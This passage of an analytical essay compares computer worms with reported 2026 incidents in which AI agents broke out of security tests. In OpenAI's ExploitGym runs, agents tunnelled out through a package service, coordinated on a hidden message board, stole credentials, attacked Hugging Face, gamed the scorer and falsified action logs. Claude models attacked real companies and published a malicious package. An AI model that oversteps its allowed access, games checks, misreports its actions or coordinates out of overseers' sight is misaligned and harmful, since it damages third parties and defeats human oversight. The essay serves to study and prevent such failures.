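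Some people proposed a second program that would replace every copy of ANIMAL and then delete itself on a set date. A popular legend says that this program ended the spread, but Walker says that nobody needed it. He had also warned them that it might miss a copy on an old tape, which would be enough to start the spread again. An expiry date in the original ANIMAL would have avoided this problem, because a copy restored from tape years later would still have contained the date.

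By Walker's account, he took care to protect the computers ANIMAL ran on but took little care over how far it spread. He relied on the program being harmless wherever it ended up, and it was, although it puzzled some engineers.

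## AI agents that went beyond what their operators intended

Walker wrote every instruction that ANIMAL carried out, so even its unexpected behavior came from his code. The operator of an AI agent instead writes a goal and sets up the computers the agent may use, and the agent works out the steps. If the agent then breaks into somebody else's computer, an explanation has to cover both the human error that gave it the opportunity and what the model did with that opportunity. OpenAI and Anthropic reported break-ins of this kind in the summer of 2026, in enough detail to examine the human error and the model's actions separately.

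Investigators had better evidence than they get from most worms, because these models write out their reasoning before they act and the companies store the text. In this section, "believed" or "wanted" means only that the agent wrote so in that text. The text may be incomplete, but the agent wrote it before the harm occurred.

### From a security test into Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to get a secret string called the flag. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. By 11 July, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

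*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company, and found that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

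The agents had no internet connection of their own, but the service that supplied them with software packages did, and they used previously unknown flaws to make it pass their requests to the internet. They also used the service as a message board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

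On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system whose owner the company could not identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the attack might have come from its own test.

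Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 attempted actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The count starts two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, when they had taken over only a third party's test program on another cloud service.

### What the agents were after

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

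Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained without solving the task. They therefore hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show them how to fool the scorer.

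The scorer OpenAI used did not make this check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, and that continuing did not raise their scores. This time, the agents made the wrong estimate that drove much of the attack.

The evidence better supports Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive. Many agents wrote that they were sure their task was impossible, and an agent that believes this has little use for a stolen solution. OpenAI's own description of agents worrying about the scorer also supports this account.

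Many of the agents also recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped because its instructions did not cover real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

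Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a potentially destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This is good evidence that the agents were careful about damage, but not that they cared about permission, since they also collected passwords and copied private data.

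The written record also has weaknesses. To deceive the scorer, the agents looked for ways to falsify the log of their actions, and about 7 percent of the logs that Wijk and colleagues examined contain false entries. All the false entries they found were small, obvious trials. They saw no attempt to fool human readers, and the agents did not seem to try to falsify their written reasoning. A more serious problem is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading, because there was far too much material for three people. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

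### Warnings before the break-in

The agents had been leaving their test environment for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The table combines OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in the package service, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
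| 27 June | They probed the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4 July | Their activity overloaded the package service and brought it down | The security team took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew of |
| 8 July | They found another way to the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its security tests the day before |
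| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | They took control of a group of OpenAI's own computers | An alert led staff to start stopping the tests |

The people who responded on 27 June knew that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but those leading the outage response a week later didn't know this. They treated the problem as a compromised server, and wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. OpenAI now lists its failure to pass on early warnings among the causes.

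As with the Morris worm and Slammer, an overload drew attention to a program that had been spreading its activity unnoticed. The test did not limit how much traffic the agents could send to the package service. If they had sent less, the 4 July outage might not have happened, and OpenAI would have had one fewer warning.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws that its agents had used, but within about a day of the restart the agents had found others. A worm can use only the flaws its author programmed it to exploit, so fixing those flaws stops its spread. Fixing one flaw was therefore much less effective against the agents than it would have been against Slammer.

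### How much of the attack the human errors explain

The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI had removed these tasks, most of the agents on the board would probably never have looked for it. The mistake resembles a coding error because the test required something its designers didn't intend.

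The flaw in the test environment was closer to a wrong estimate. OpenAI had built and tested limits, but misjudged what its agents could do with a shared service connected to the internet.

OpenAI also ran these tests without its monitors, which are programs that read its models' reasoning and raise an alarm at signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, since the agents described their plans quite openly. However, OpenAI improved its detection of this behavior after studying the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done less well.

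OpenAI had also left out the instructions and safety software that come with its public products. This was partly deliberate, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without restrictions. In later experiments, adding the usual instructions and software reduced the models' attempts to break into systems outside the test, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but an effect of that size suggests that the same model can be dangerous in one setting and fairly well behaved in another.

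The model's behavior also contributed to the harm. Most agents joined in, but some with the same instructions and opportunities declined. The agents could also have reported that their task was impossible and stopped, in which case the human errors would have harmed no one outside OpenAI.

OpenAI's training had taught the research model not to stop. Companies train such models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model that finds an unintended way to earn the reward learns to do so again, which is called reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular update time on a small social media site that had no function for setting it. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over the course of training. Messages between agents that were supposed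 to be isolated also became more serious.

The model's choice therefore also has a human error behind it. OpenAI wanted persistence and underestimated what else it was rewarding. Morris made a wrong estimate too, but nobody could have predicted the result of OpenAI's by reading a line of code. The company could have seen it only by examining what its agents were doing during training, and it did not look closely enough until after the break-in.

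Arguably, the human errors in July explain why the agents could reach Hugging Face and why so many of them did, while habits they learned in training explain why they attacked it once they could. Correcting either might have prevented the harm. Correcting the human errors would have been easier, since OpenAI already had most of the necessary tools.

### Three break-ins from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organizations, with four runs attacking the same one.

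All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

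The most serious case involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, and its name happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude could not reach the simulated company, then found the real one and attacked it. It collected passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run, it eventually recognized that the target was real but did not stop.

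Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the site from which the LiteLLM malware had spread a few months earlier. It had found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a package that didn't exist, so it created one with that name. Publishing it required a PyPI account, which required an email address, and Claude spent a long time trying to get a phone number so it could register one. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages, and Claude used credentials it obtained this way to get further into that company's systems.

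Mythos 5 had considered early on that the internet might be real, in which case publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It later decided the internet was not real, because it did not recognize the certificates that secured its connections and took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

In the last case, an unreleased research model failed to reach its simulated target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the machine was real and stopped.

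Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. That seems right for most of each run. The open internet connection resembles a coding error because the environment did something its designers didn't intend, and closing it would have prevented all three break-ins. There was also no stated boundary, and Anthropic thinks that listing which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

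The false statement about internet access in the instructions made things worse. It was meant to describe a limit, but once that limit was gone, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a reason to treat every real computer as simulated and to dismiss its correct suspicion that they were real.

But Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully cover Opus 4.7. It says that when a model recognized a real system and kept going, the model assumed that the system was part of the challenge. In describing the four runs, however, Anthropic gives this reasoning for only two. In the other two, Claude apparently knew that the target company was real and continued anyway, which an open network connection doesn't explain.

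Anthropic also notes that its newest model was the only one to stop. It is unclear whether this would hold up, which would be encouraging, because the three models faced different situations and there was only one incident for each. Even the newest model had already broken into a company before it stopped.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor measure of how readily Claude attacks real systems, because an agent that can reach its simulated target has no need to look for another. A better measure would count only the runs in which Claude got stuck and could reach a real system.

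These break-ins were also much less noticeable than OpenAI's. The earliest was in April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. By then Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three organizations, and neither had detected anything. Administrators found most of the worms that spread out of control because machines slowed down or crashed, which did not happen here.

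### How common this is

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). All three companies disclosed their incidents within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The timing probably reflects a search for old incidents more than a rise in new ones, since Anthropic's incidents had happened up to three months earlier.

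*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five leading models examined by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to cheat on its security tests, at rates between 8 and 14 percent. The institute considers these figures a lower bound, since it may have missed some attempts. In about half of the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than its intended target.

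These percentages are thousands of times higher than the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's records. The figures don't conflict, because the institute counted attempts to cheat of any kind, most of which would have harmed nobody outside the test, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins at real organizations. An attempt can become a break-in only if the agent can get out of the test environment, so the quality of that environment accounts for much of the difference.

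### Why none of these agents was a worm

None of these agents copied itself to another computer. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and their number grew because the company launched more of them on 10 and 11 July. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out of its test environment in any of the three cases.

Some of the code that the agents installed elsewhere came closer to self-propagation. On Hugging Face's servers, they installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds. It could carry out an agent's orders, but it contained no model and did not spread by itself. The package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems only because those systems downloaded it. Like the LiteLLM malware, it could not spread by itself.

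Each agent had a limited budget for its task, and many had used theirs up by the morning of 12 July, including all the main coordinators of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the agents had found nothing useful there. The budgets worked like an expiry date, although nobody had set them for that purpose. When OpenAI finally understood what was happening, it could also shut down the remaining agents at the source, which Morris had no way of doing.

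Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff began cleaning up, removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Axios reported that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

To spread like a worm, an agent would need the abilities these agents showed: finding flaws, stealing credentials and running programs on other people's machines. It would also need a model to run on at each new host. Copying a large model means moving a very large file to a machine powerful enough to run it, and most computers aren't powerful enough. An agent could avoid this by carrying only its instructions and connecting to a model elsewhere, but then whoever runs that model could cut the agent off, much as PyPI cut off the LiteLLM malware.

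Models that anyone can download reduce this obstacle. Hugging Face analyzed the attack with one of them, GLM-5.2, on its own computers because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands. OpenAI expects such models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

Researchers have built worms of this kind in the laboratory. ClawWorm appeared in March 2026, and a Toronto-led team, Guan and colleagues, followed in June with a worm built in isolation. Laboratory tests can show that a worm copies itself, but not how far it would spread on networks whose owners are patching flaws and blocking traffic. Even human authors whose worms copied themselves successfully usually got the spread wrong.

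Also in March, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber predicted that an agent worm was months away. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organizations in Anthropic's tests make that prediction seem less far-fetched, though they don't fulfill it, because the agents worked out for themselves how to get into real organizations' systems.

### Behavior that spreads without copies

OpenAI's agents passed their methods to one another, although they did not copy themselves. One agent started the message board on 8 July by asking for help with an impossible task, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. When one agent found a working password or a way to reach the internet, the others no longer had to find their own.

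Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would show other agents how to cheat. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were about to run out of budget. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access without breaking in again.

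The habit of leaving messages had also spread through training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and the training rewarded some agents that used such channels. Wiping the board on 5 July removed the messages but not what the model had learned, which probably helps explain why its agents built another board three days later.

One incident can't show whether the agents cheated because they saw others do it or because they all started with the same bad habits. The agent that dropped its objection after reading "GO" shows that a message could change what an agent did, but many of the others might have attacked Hugging Face anyway.

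If the agents did learn to cheat partly from each other's example, the habit could have spread much as a worm does. Suppose each cheating agent has a 40 percent chance of passing the habit on to each of its neighbors, the honest agents that can see what it does. With two neighbors, it converts 0.8 agents on average, and the cheating dies out. With three, it converts 1.2, and the cheating grows until few honest neighbors are left. Even if the chance were 5 percent, 21 neighbors would be enough for the habit to spread.

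Every agent that posted on OpenAI's message board could reach every reader, so the attack would have spread even if each reader had only a small chance of being persuaded. More than 90 percent joined. Imitation was probably not the only cause, since these agents also had impossible tasks and expected to benefit from one another's discoveries. Keeping the agents from reading one another's messages would have prevented the spread, but a reinfection check or a cap on copies would not have, because the number of agents was not the problem.

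## Is careless release the likelier route to harm from AI agents?

The worm cases give reason to worry that people who mean no harm will start AI agents without adequate tests or limits. Most warnings about agents instead concern criminals who might use them, or agents that might pursue their own goals. The argument for putting the worry about carelessness first has four premises.

1. In past worms, errors explain much of the gap between the harm the authors intended and the harm they did.
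2. Careless operators far outnumber malicious ones.
3. AI agents share the features that made small errors costly in worms, which are speed, wide access and weak limits.
4. Safeguards aimed at bad intent do not catch honest mistakes.

Therefore, careless release is likelier to cause harm than malice or an AI's own bad goals.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all four premises are true. The number of harmful incidents a group causes depends on its size and on how often its members cause harm. Suppose careless operators outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, and half of the malicious ones succeed. Careless operators cause more incidents only if more than 1 in 2,000 of them has an accident. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it. The premises also don't cover how often an AI's own goals cause harm, so comparing that risk with careless release needs separate evidence.

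### What the worms support

Programming errors account for nearly all the damage from Slammer's traffic and most of the unusable machines in the Morris outbreak. But the damage from several of the costliest worms was intentional. NotPetya's authors meant to destroy computers in Ukraine, and WannaCry's authors demanded ransom. Code Red did very little damage until somebody fixed its main bug.

NotPetya probably doesn't support the premise, even if the premise concerns only harm beyond what an author wanted. It did billions of dollars' worth of damage, much of it abroad, but probably through its authors' indifference to foreign victims rather than through error. The premise holds for the Morris worm, Welchia and probably Slammer, but these are famous partly because their errors didn't stop them from spreading.

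The comparison is also weak because nearly all the people who wrote these worms were breaking into other people's computers, whereas most people who run AI agents have permission to use the machines they start with. The closest counterparts to people who run agents are Shoch and Hupp at Xerox and Walker with ANIMAL, whose programs did little lasting harm. Two cases can't establish a rule, especially as both programs had some sensible precautions. The worms are good evidence that a small error can have a huge effect, but we can't infer much from them about how often well-meaning people cause disasters.

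### Counting incidents by cause

No one has counted careless and malicious operators, so incident counts have to serve as a proxy. The count that most favors careless release as the likelier route to harm comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, checked them against more detailed sources, and kept 199 in which the agent's own choice of action led to the harm or to an attacker's success. Of these incidents, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker.

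Typical cases are mundane. For example, a coding agent deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data skills. An email assistant was told only to suggest deletions, but it lost track of that instruction and deleted more than 200 messages.

AI models did most of the labeling, which could have introduced errors. When another model labeled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. That rule leaves out cases like the spying campaign, listed on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 percent of its intrusions. The figure of 62 out of 72 therefore can't show that carelessness causes more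 harm than misuse.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, did include misuse, and their result is much closer to even.

| Source and scope | Harmful incidents without an attacker | Harmful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: agents, excluding those that obeyed a malicious owner | 62 | 10 |
| Kumar and colleagues: all records, including physical systems such as robots | 87 | 92 |
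| Kumar and colleagues: only generative AI systems that took the action themselves | 34 | 44 |

The last row is the fairest comparison for AI agents, and it has slightly more attacks than accidents. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge, so their search may have been more likely to find attacks than accidents.

The share of incidents without an attacker may also be growing. Wang and colleagues kept 13 such incidents from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. However, these figures include tests by AI companies, which published a good deal about their own agents' failures in 2026.

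Across AI incidents of every kind, however, the proportion caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, and fraud has grown as a share of the total, so the trend is evidence about deepfakes more than about agents.

None of these databases can show how likely an agent is to cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Even the number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) screened 3,754 records from two general databases and kept 695, far more than either agent catalog contains.

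Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts "track who publishes". A thief whose agent succeeds will keep quiet, and a company whose agent deleted its customers' data may do the same. They also count each campaign once, however many victims it has, so a spying operation against 30 organizations counts the same as the loss of one family's photos.

Better reporting would help with some of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents to find common causes. But Kumar and colleagues note that even NASA's aviation reports can't be used to estimate how often a type of event happens, because pilots and others file them voluntarily.

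The databases also have no category for carelessness. An incident without an attacker may be a pure accident, and it isn't always clear who should have been more careful. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The customer had hardly been careless, and if anyone was, it was whoever let the agent do development work on the same database the live site used.

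Careless operators almost certainly outnumber malicious ones, since few people who use agents are criminals. But the recorded harm is split fairly evenly between the two groups, which suggests that a malicious operator is far more likely to cause harm than a careless one.

### What happens when an agent makes a mistake

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that wide access makes an agent's mistakes damaging. They rebuilt 96 incidents as simulations and gave nearly all of them a matching version that removed only the hazard blamed in the original report. In the Replit simulation, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests wipe the live database. In the matching version, the tests use a temporary database.

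Agents built on five current models repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard, but in at most 1 percent without it. Differences between the simulations explained 75 percent of the variation in the rate of harm, and differences between the models only 2 percent. This supports the argument, because operators decide what an agent can reach. But the five models were all fairly recent. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 simulated incidents that none of the five reproduced, so the 2 percent figure understates how much the choice of model matters.

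But most agents don't copy themselves, and self-copying did the most to multiply errors in worms. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same agent with the same hazard, and it deletes the live database at a quarter of them. Those 250 failures are serious, but they don't cause others. The harm grows in proportion to the number of customers, as it would with a faulty appliance, not exponentially as with Slammer. An exception would be agents that pass on their methods, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

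An agent can also notice that something is wrong, whereas a worm repeats its mistake until somebody stops it. When Wang and colleagues ran the Replit simulation with two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in any of their six runs.

The agents did much worse on an incident with less obvious signs of danger. The user's files were stored in Apple's cloud, and the computer held only empty placeholders for them. In all six runs, the agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

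Wang and colleagues took a set of simulations that the models nearly always failed and added a note to every tool result, warning the agent of the specific hazard and what it would cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in only 1 of 40 runs. The other models improved less and still did harm in up to 62 percent of runs. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83 and 98 percent. An agent can therefore avoid a mistake that a fixed program would keep making, but often only if somebody has already identified the danger.

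Agents can also make things worse by working around an obstacle. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, an agent did something of at least medium severity on the researchers' scale, such as searching private files or getting around access controls. In half of those runs, the agent didn't tell the user.

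One agent in a trial run had to fetch a text file that didn't exist from a researcher's website. It guessed at other addresses, where a simpler program would have reported that the file was missing and stopped. It then found the researcher's page on a code-sharing site and downloaded every text file there. One file held a collection of dangerous requests for testing AI safety, including some for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

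Much of this behavior would have harmed nobody, so the 65 percent rate doesn't measure how often the agents did damage. Jha and colleagues also gave most of the agents full access to the test computer, as they believe many users do. Still, their results suggest that an agent's ability to improvise has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that it is most likely to extend the harm when a task can't be done as the user asked.

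### Safeguards that look for bad intent

Much work on securing agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. The defenses look for such instructions, so they don't catch an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake. A model that resists attackers well can still be dangerous to its own user. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 runs with untrusted instructions, most of them prompt injections, but did harm in 26 percent of runs without an attacker.

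Many safeguards work regardless of intent. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete it, whether by mistake, on a criminal's orders or for reasons of its own. Wang and colleagues tested several such limits, and the five models did no harm in 135 runs when a simulated user had to confirm risky actions. Confirmation made the agents somewhat less useful, with one model finishing only 7 of 27 tasks, against 94 of 234 with no defense. Real users may do worse than the simulated one, which never approved an action that wasn't requested in the task.

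Some limits work better against accidents than against attackers, because attackers can look for ways around them. Fixed checks on an agent's tools, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions, kept harm to 26 of 730 runs, or about 4 percent. When the researchers altered the simulations to get around the checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 runs, or 28 percent.

The premise is therefore true of defenses that look for attackers, but it doesn't show that accidents are hard to prevent. Accidents may be the easiest kind of harm to prevent, if somebody sets the limits. A careless operator is unlikely to set them, so companies have reason to build limits into their agents instead of leaving them to the customer.

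### Random failures and bad goals

None of the four premises helps to compare carelessness with an AI's own bad goals. The closest thing to a general theory of that comparison comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, and they divide a model's error into two parts:

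error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias. Its variance is 16 and its incoherence is 1. Both models have an average squared error of 16.

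The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers describe as noisy.

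"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future AIs may "sometimes cause industrial accidents" but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". This supports part of the argument that careless release is the likelier route to harm, since it suggests that confusion is a more likely cause of harm than bad goals.

However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random rather than due to bias, so a model can make fewer mistakes of both kinds and still become more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the goals in their tests were well specified, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI's agents seem to be an example. Their training had rewarded persistence, and so many of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that it looks more like a shared tendency than random error.

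Random failures can also occur without careless release. If an agent goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, an operator who tries it ten times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure, so a later failure may be a pure accident. A mistake that the agent makes nearly every time is easier to foresee, and an operator who never tried the task is more to blame for it.

Many of the known mistakes seem to be repeatable. Wang and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in each of 208 simulated runs and let the same model choose again five times. They classified only 14 as rare slips. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because restarting from the same point removes the randomness that builds up over a long run. But it does mean that an agent can make the same error consistently without having a bad goal, as when it always wipes the database by running the tests while trying to fix a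 bug.

Researchers who worry more about bad goals can point to a growing number of incidents. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as "the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems" and consider it a potentially catastrophic risk. They searched more than 183,000 records of AI conversations posted on X and found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but the researchers consider them "concerning precursors to more serious scheming".

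The total of 698 is larger than either agent catalog, but its category is much looser. An incident could qualify if the agent went against its user's wishes, even if it hid nothing. One of the researchers' examples, coding agents that got around a safeguard and deleted important files, could just as well appear in a list of accidents.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies a stricter test and lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and concealed something, though no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. METR chose many of the cases because they were interesting, and 18 came from its own tests, so they show that such behavior exists but not how common it is.

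The 72 real-world harms described by Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between mistakes and bad goals. In 44, the agent acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step that nobody had required it to check. In 17, it went beyond its task or broke an explicit rule. Even if all 17 came from bad goals, which is a generous assumption, ordinary mistakes were more than twice as common.

### Will companies learn from their accidents?

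In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) accept that accidents will happen but expect companies to learn to prevent most of them. They write that "deployers and developers should have the primary responsibility" for preventing accidents, and that market forces will often give them enough reason to do so, with regulation filling the gaps. They also argue that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

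They also expect adoption to be gradual, with an AI system having to prove itself on less critical tasks before people trust it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be trusted with another task. In one of their examples, Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, did better than its more aggressive self-driving car rivals, Cruise and Uber.

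This argument is persuasive when the careless company suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. But Slammer's victims included airline passengers who had never run a database, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Narayanan and Kapoor say companies raced to cut corners on safety in the past because they could make others bear the consequences, and they think regulation can stop this. Their optimism about agents that break into other people's systems therefore depends on rules that are mostly still proposals. Some companies have also given agents access to live databases before there was much reason to trust the agents.

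Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting aside a category of "speculative risk", and to the idea that controlling AI systems is enough without also making their goals safe. The objection is right on the narrow point about priorities, because not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero.

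Others are more concerned about deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson points to attacks on computers and biological threats, and argues that the danger could justify the government stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, reply that stronger defenses would work better than restrictions. They note that worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and people responded by improving software and patching it faster rather than by limiting internet access.

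But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait while an organization slowly adopts a technology. The pressures that make a company more careful don't apply to criminals in the same way. If companies learn from their accidents, as the two expect, malice could account for a growing share of the harm that remains.

### Likelier is not worse

Even if carelessness causes the most incidents, it may not cause the most harm. The invented figures below show how much a cause's share of incidents can differ from its share of harm.

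| Route to harm | Expected incidents a year | Average cost | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless release | 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Deliberate misuse | 50 | $2 million | $100 million |
| An AI's own bad goals | 0.01 (a 1 in 100 chance) | $10 billion | $100 million |

In this example, carelessness causes 95 percent of the incidents but only 20 percent of the expected harm. That share depends heavily on the 1 in 100 chance, which nobody knows how to estimate. It would be about 4 percent if the chance were 1 in 10, and 31 percent if it were 1 in 1,000.

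In defense of the argument, careless releases can also have rare and very costly results, which an average of ordinary incidents leaves out. Slammer, a single program, disrupted banks, airlines and most of a country's internet service in one weekend. Adding a 1 in 200 chance each year of a careless accident that costs $10 billion doubles the first row to $100 million, which makes the three routes equal.

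Real figures would be better, but the severity of AI incidents is hard even to rate. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two experts who independently rated the harm in the same ten incidents reached only "fair" agreement on a standard scale.

It is also not always best to spend money on the risk with the largest expected cost. Suppose $1 million spent on access limits would prevent a tenth of the careless harm in the table, or $5 million, while the same sum spent on research into AI goals would reduce the risk from those goals by a hundredth, or $1 million. The limits would then be the better purchase, although they address the smaller problem. These numbers are invented, and with others the research could be the better purchase.

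### One break-in, two causes

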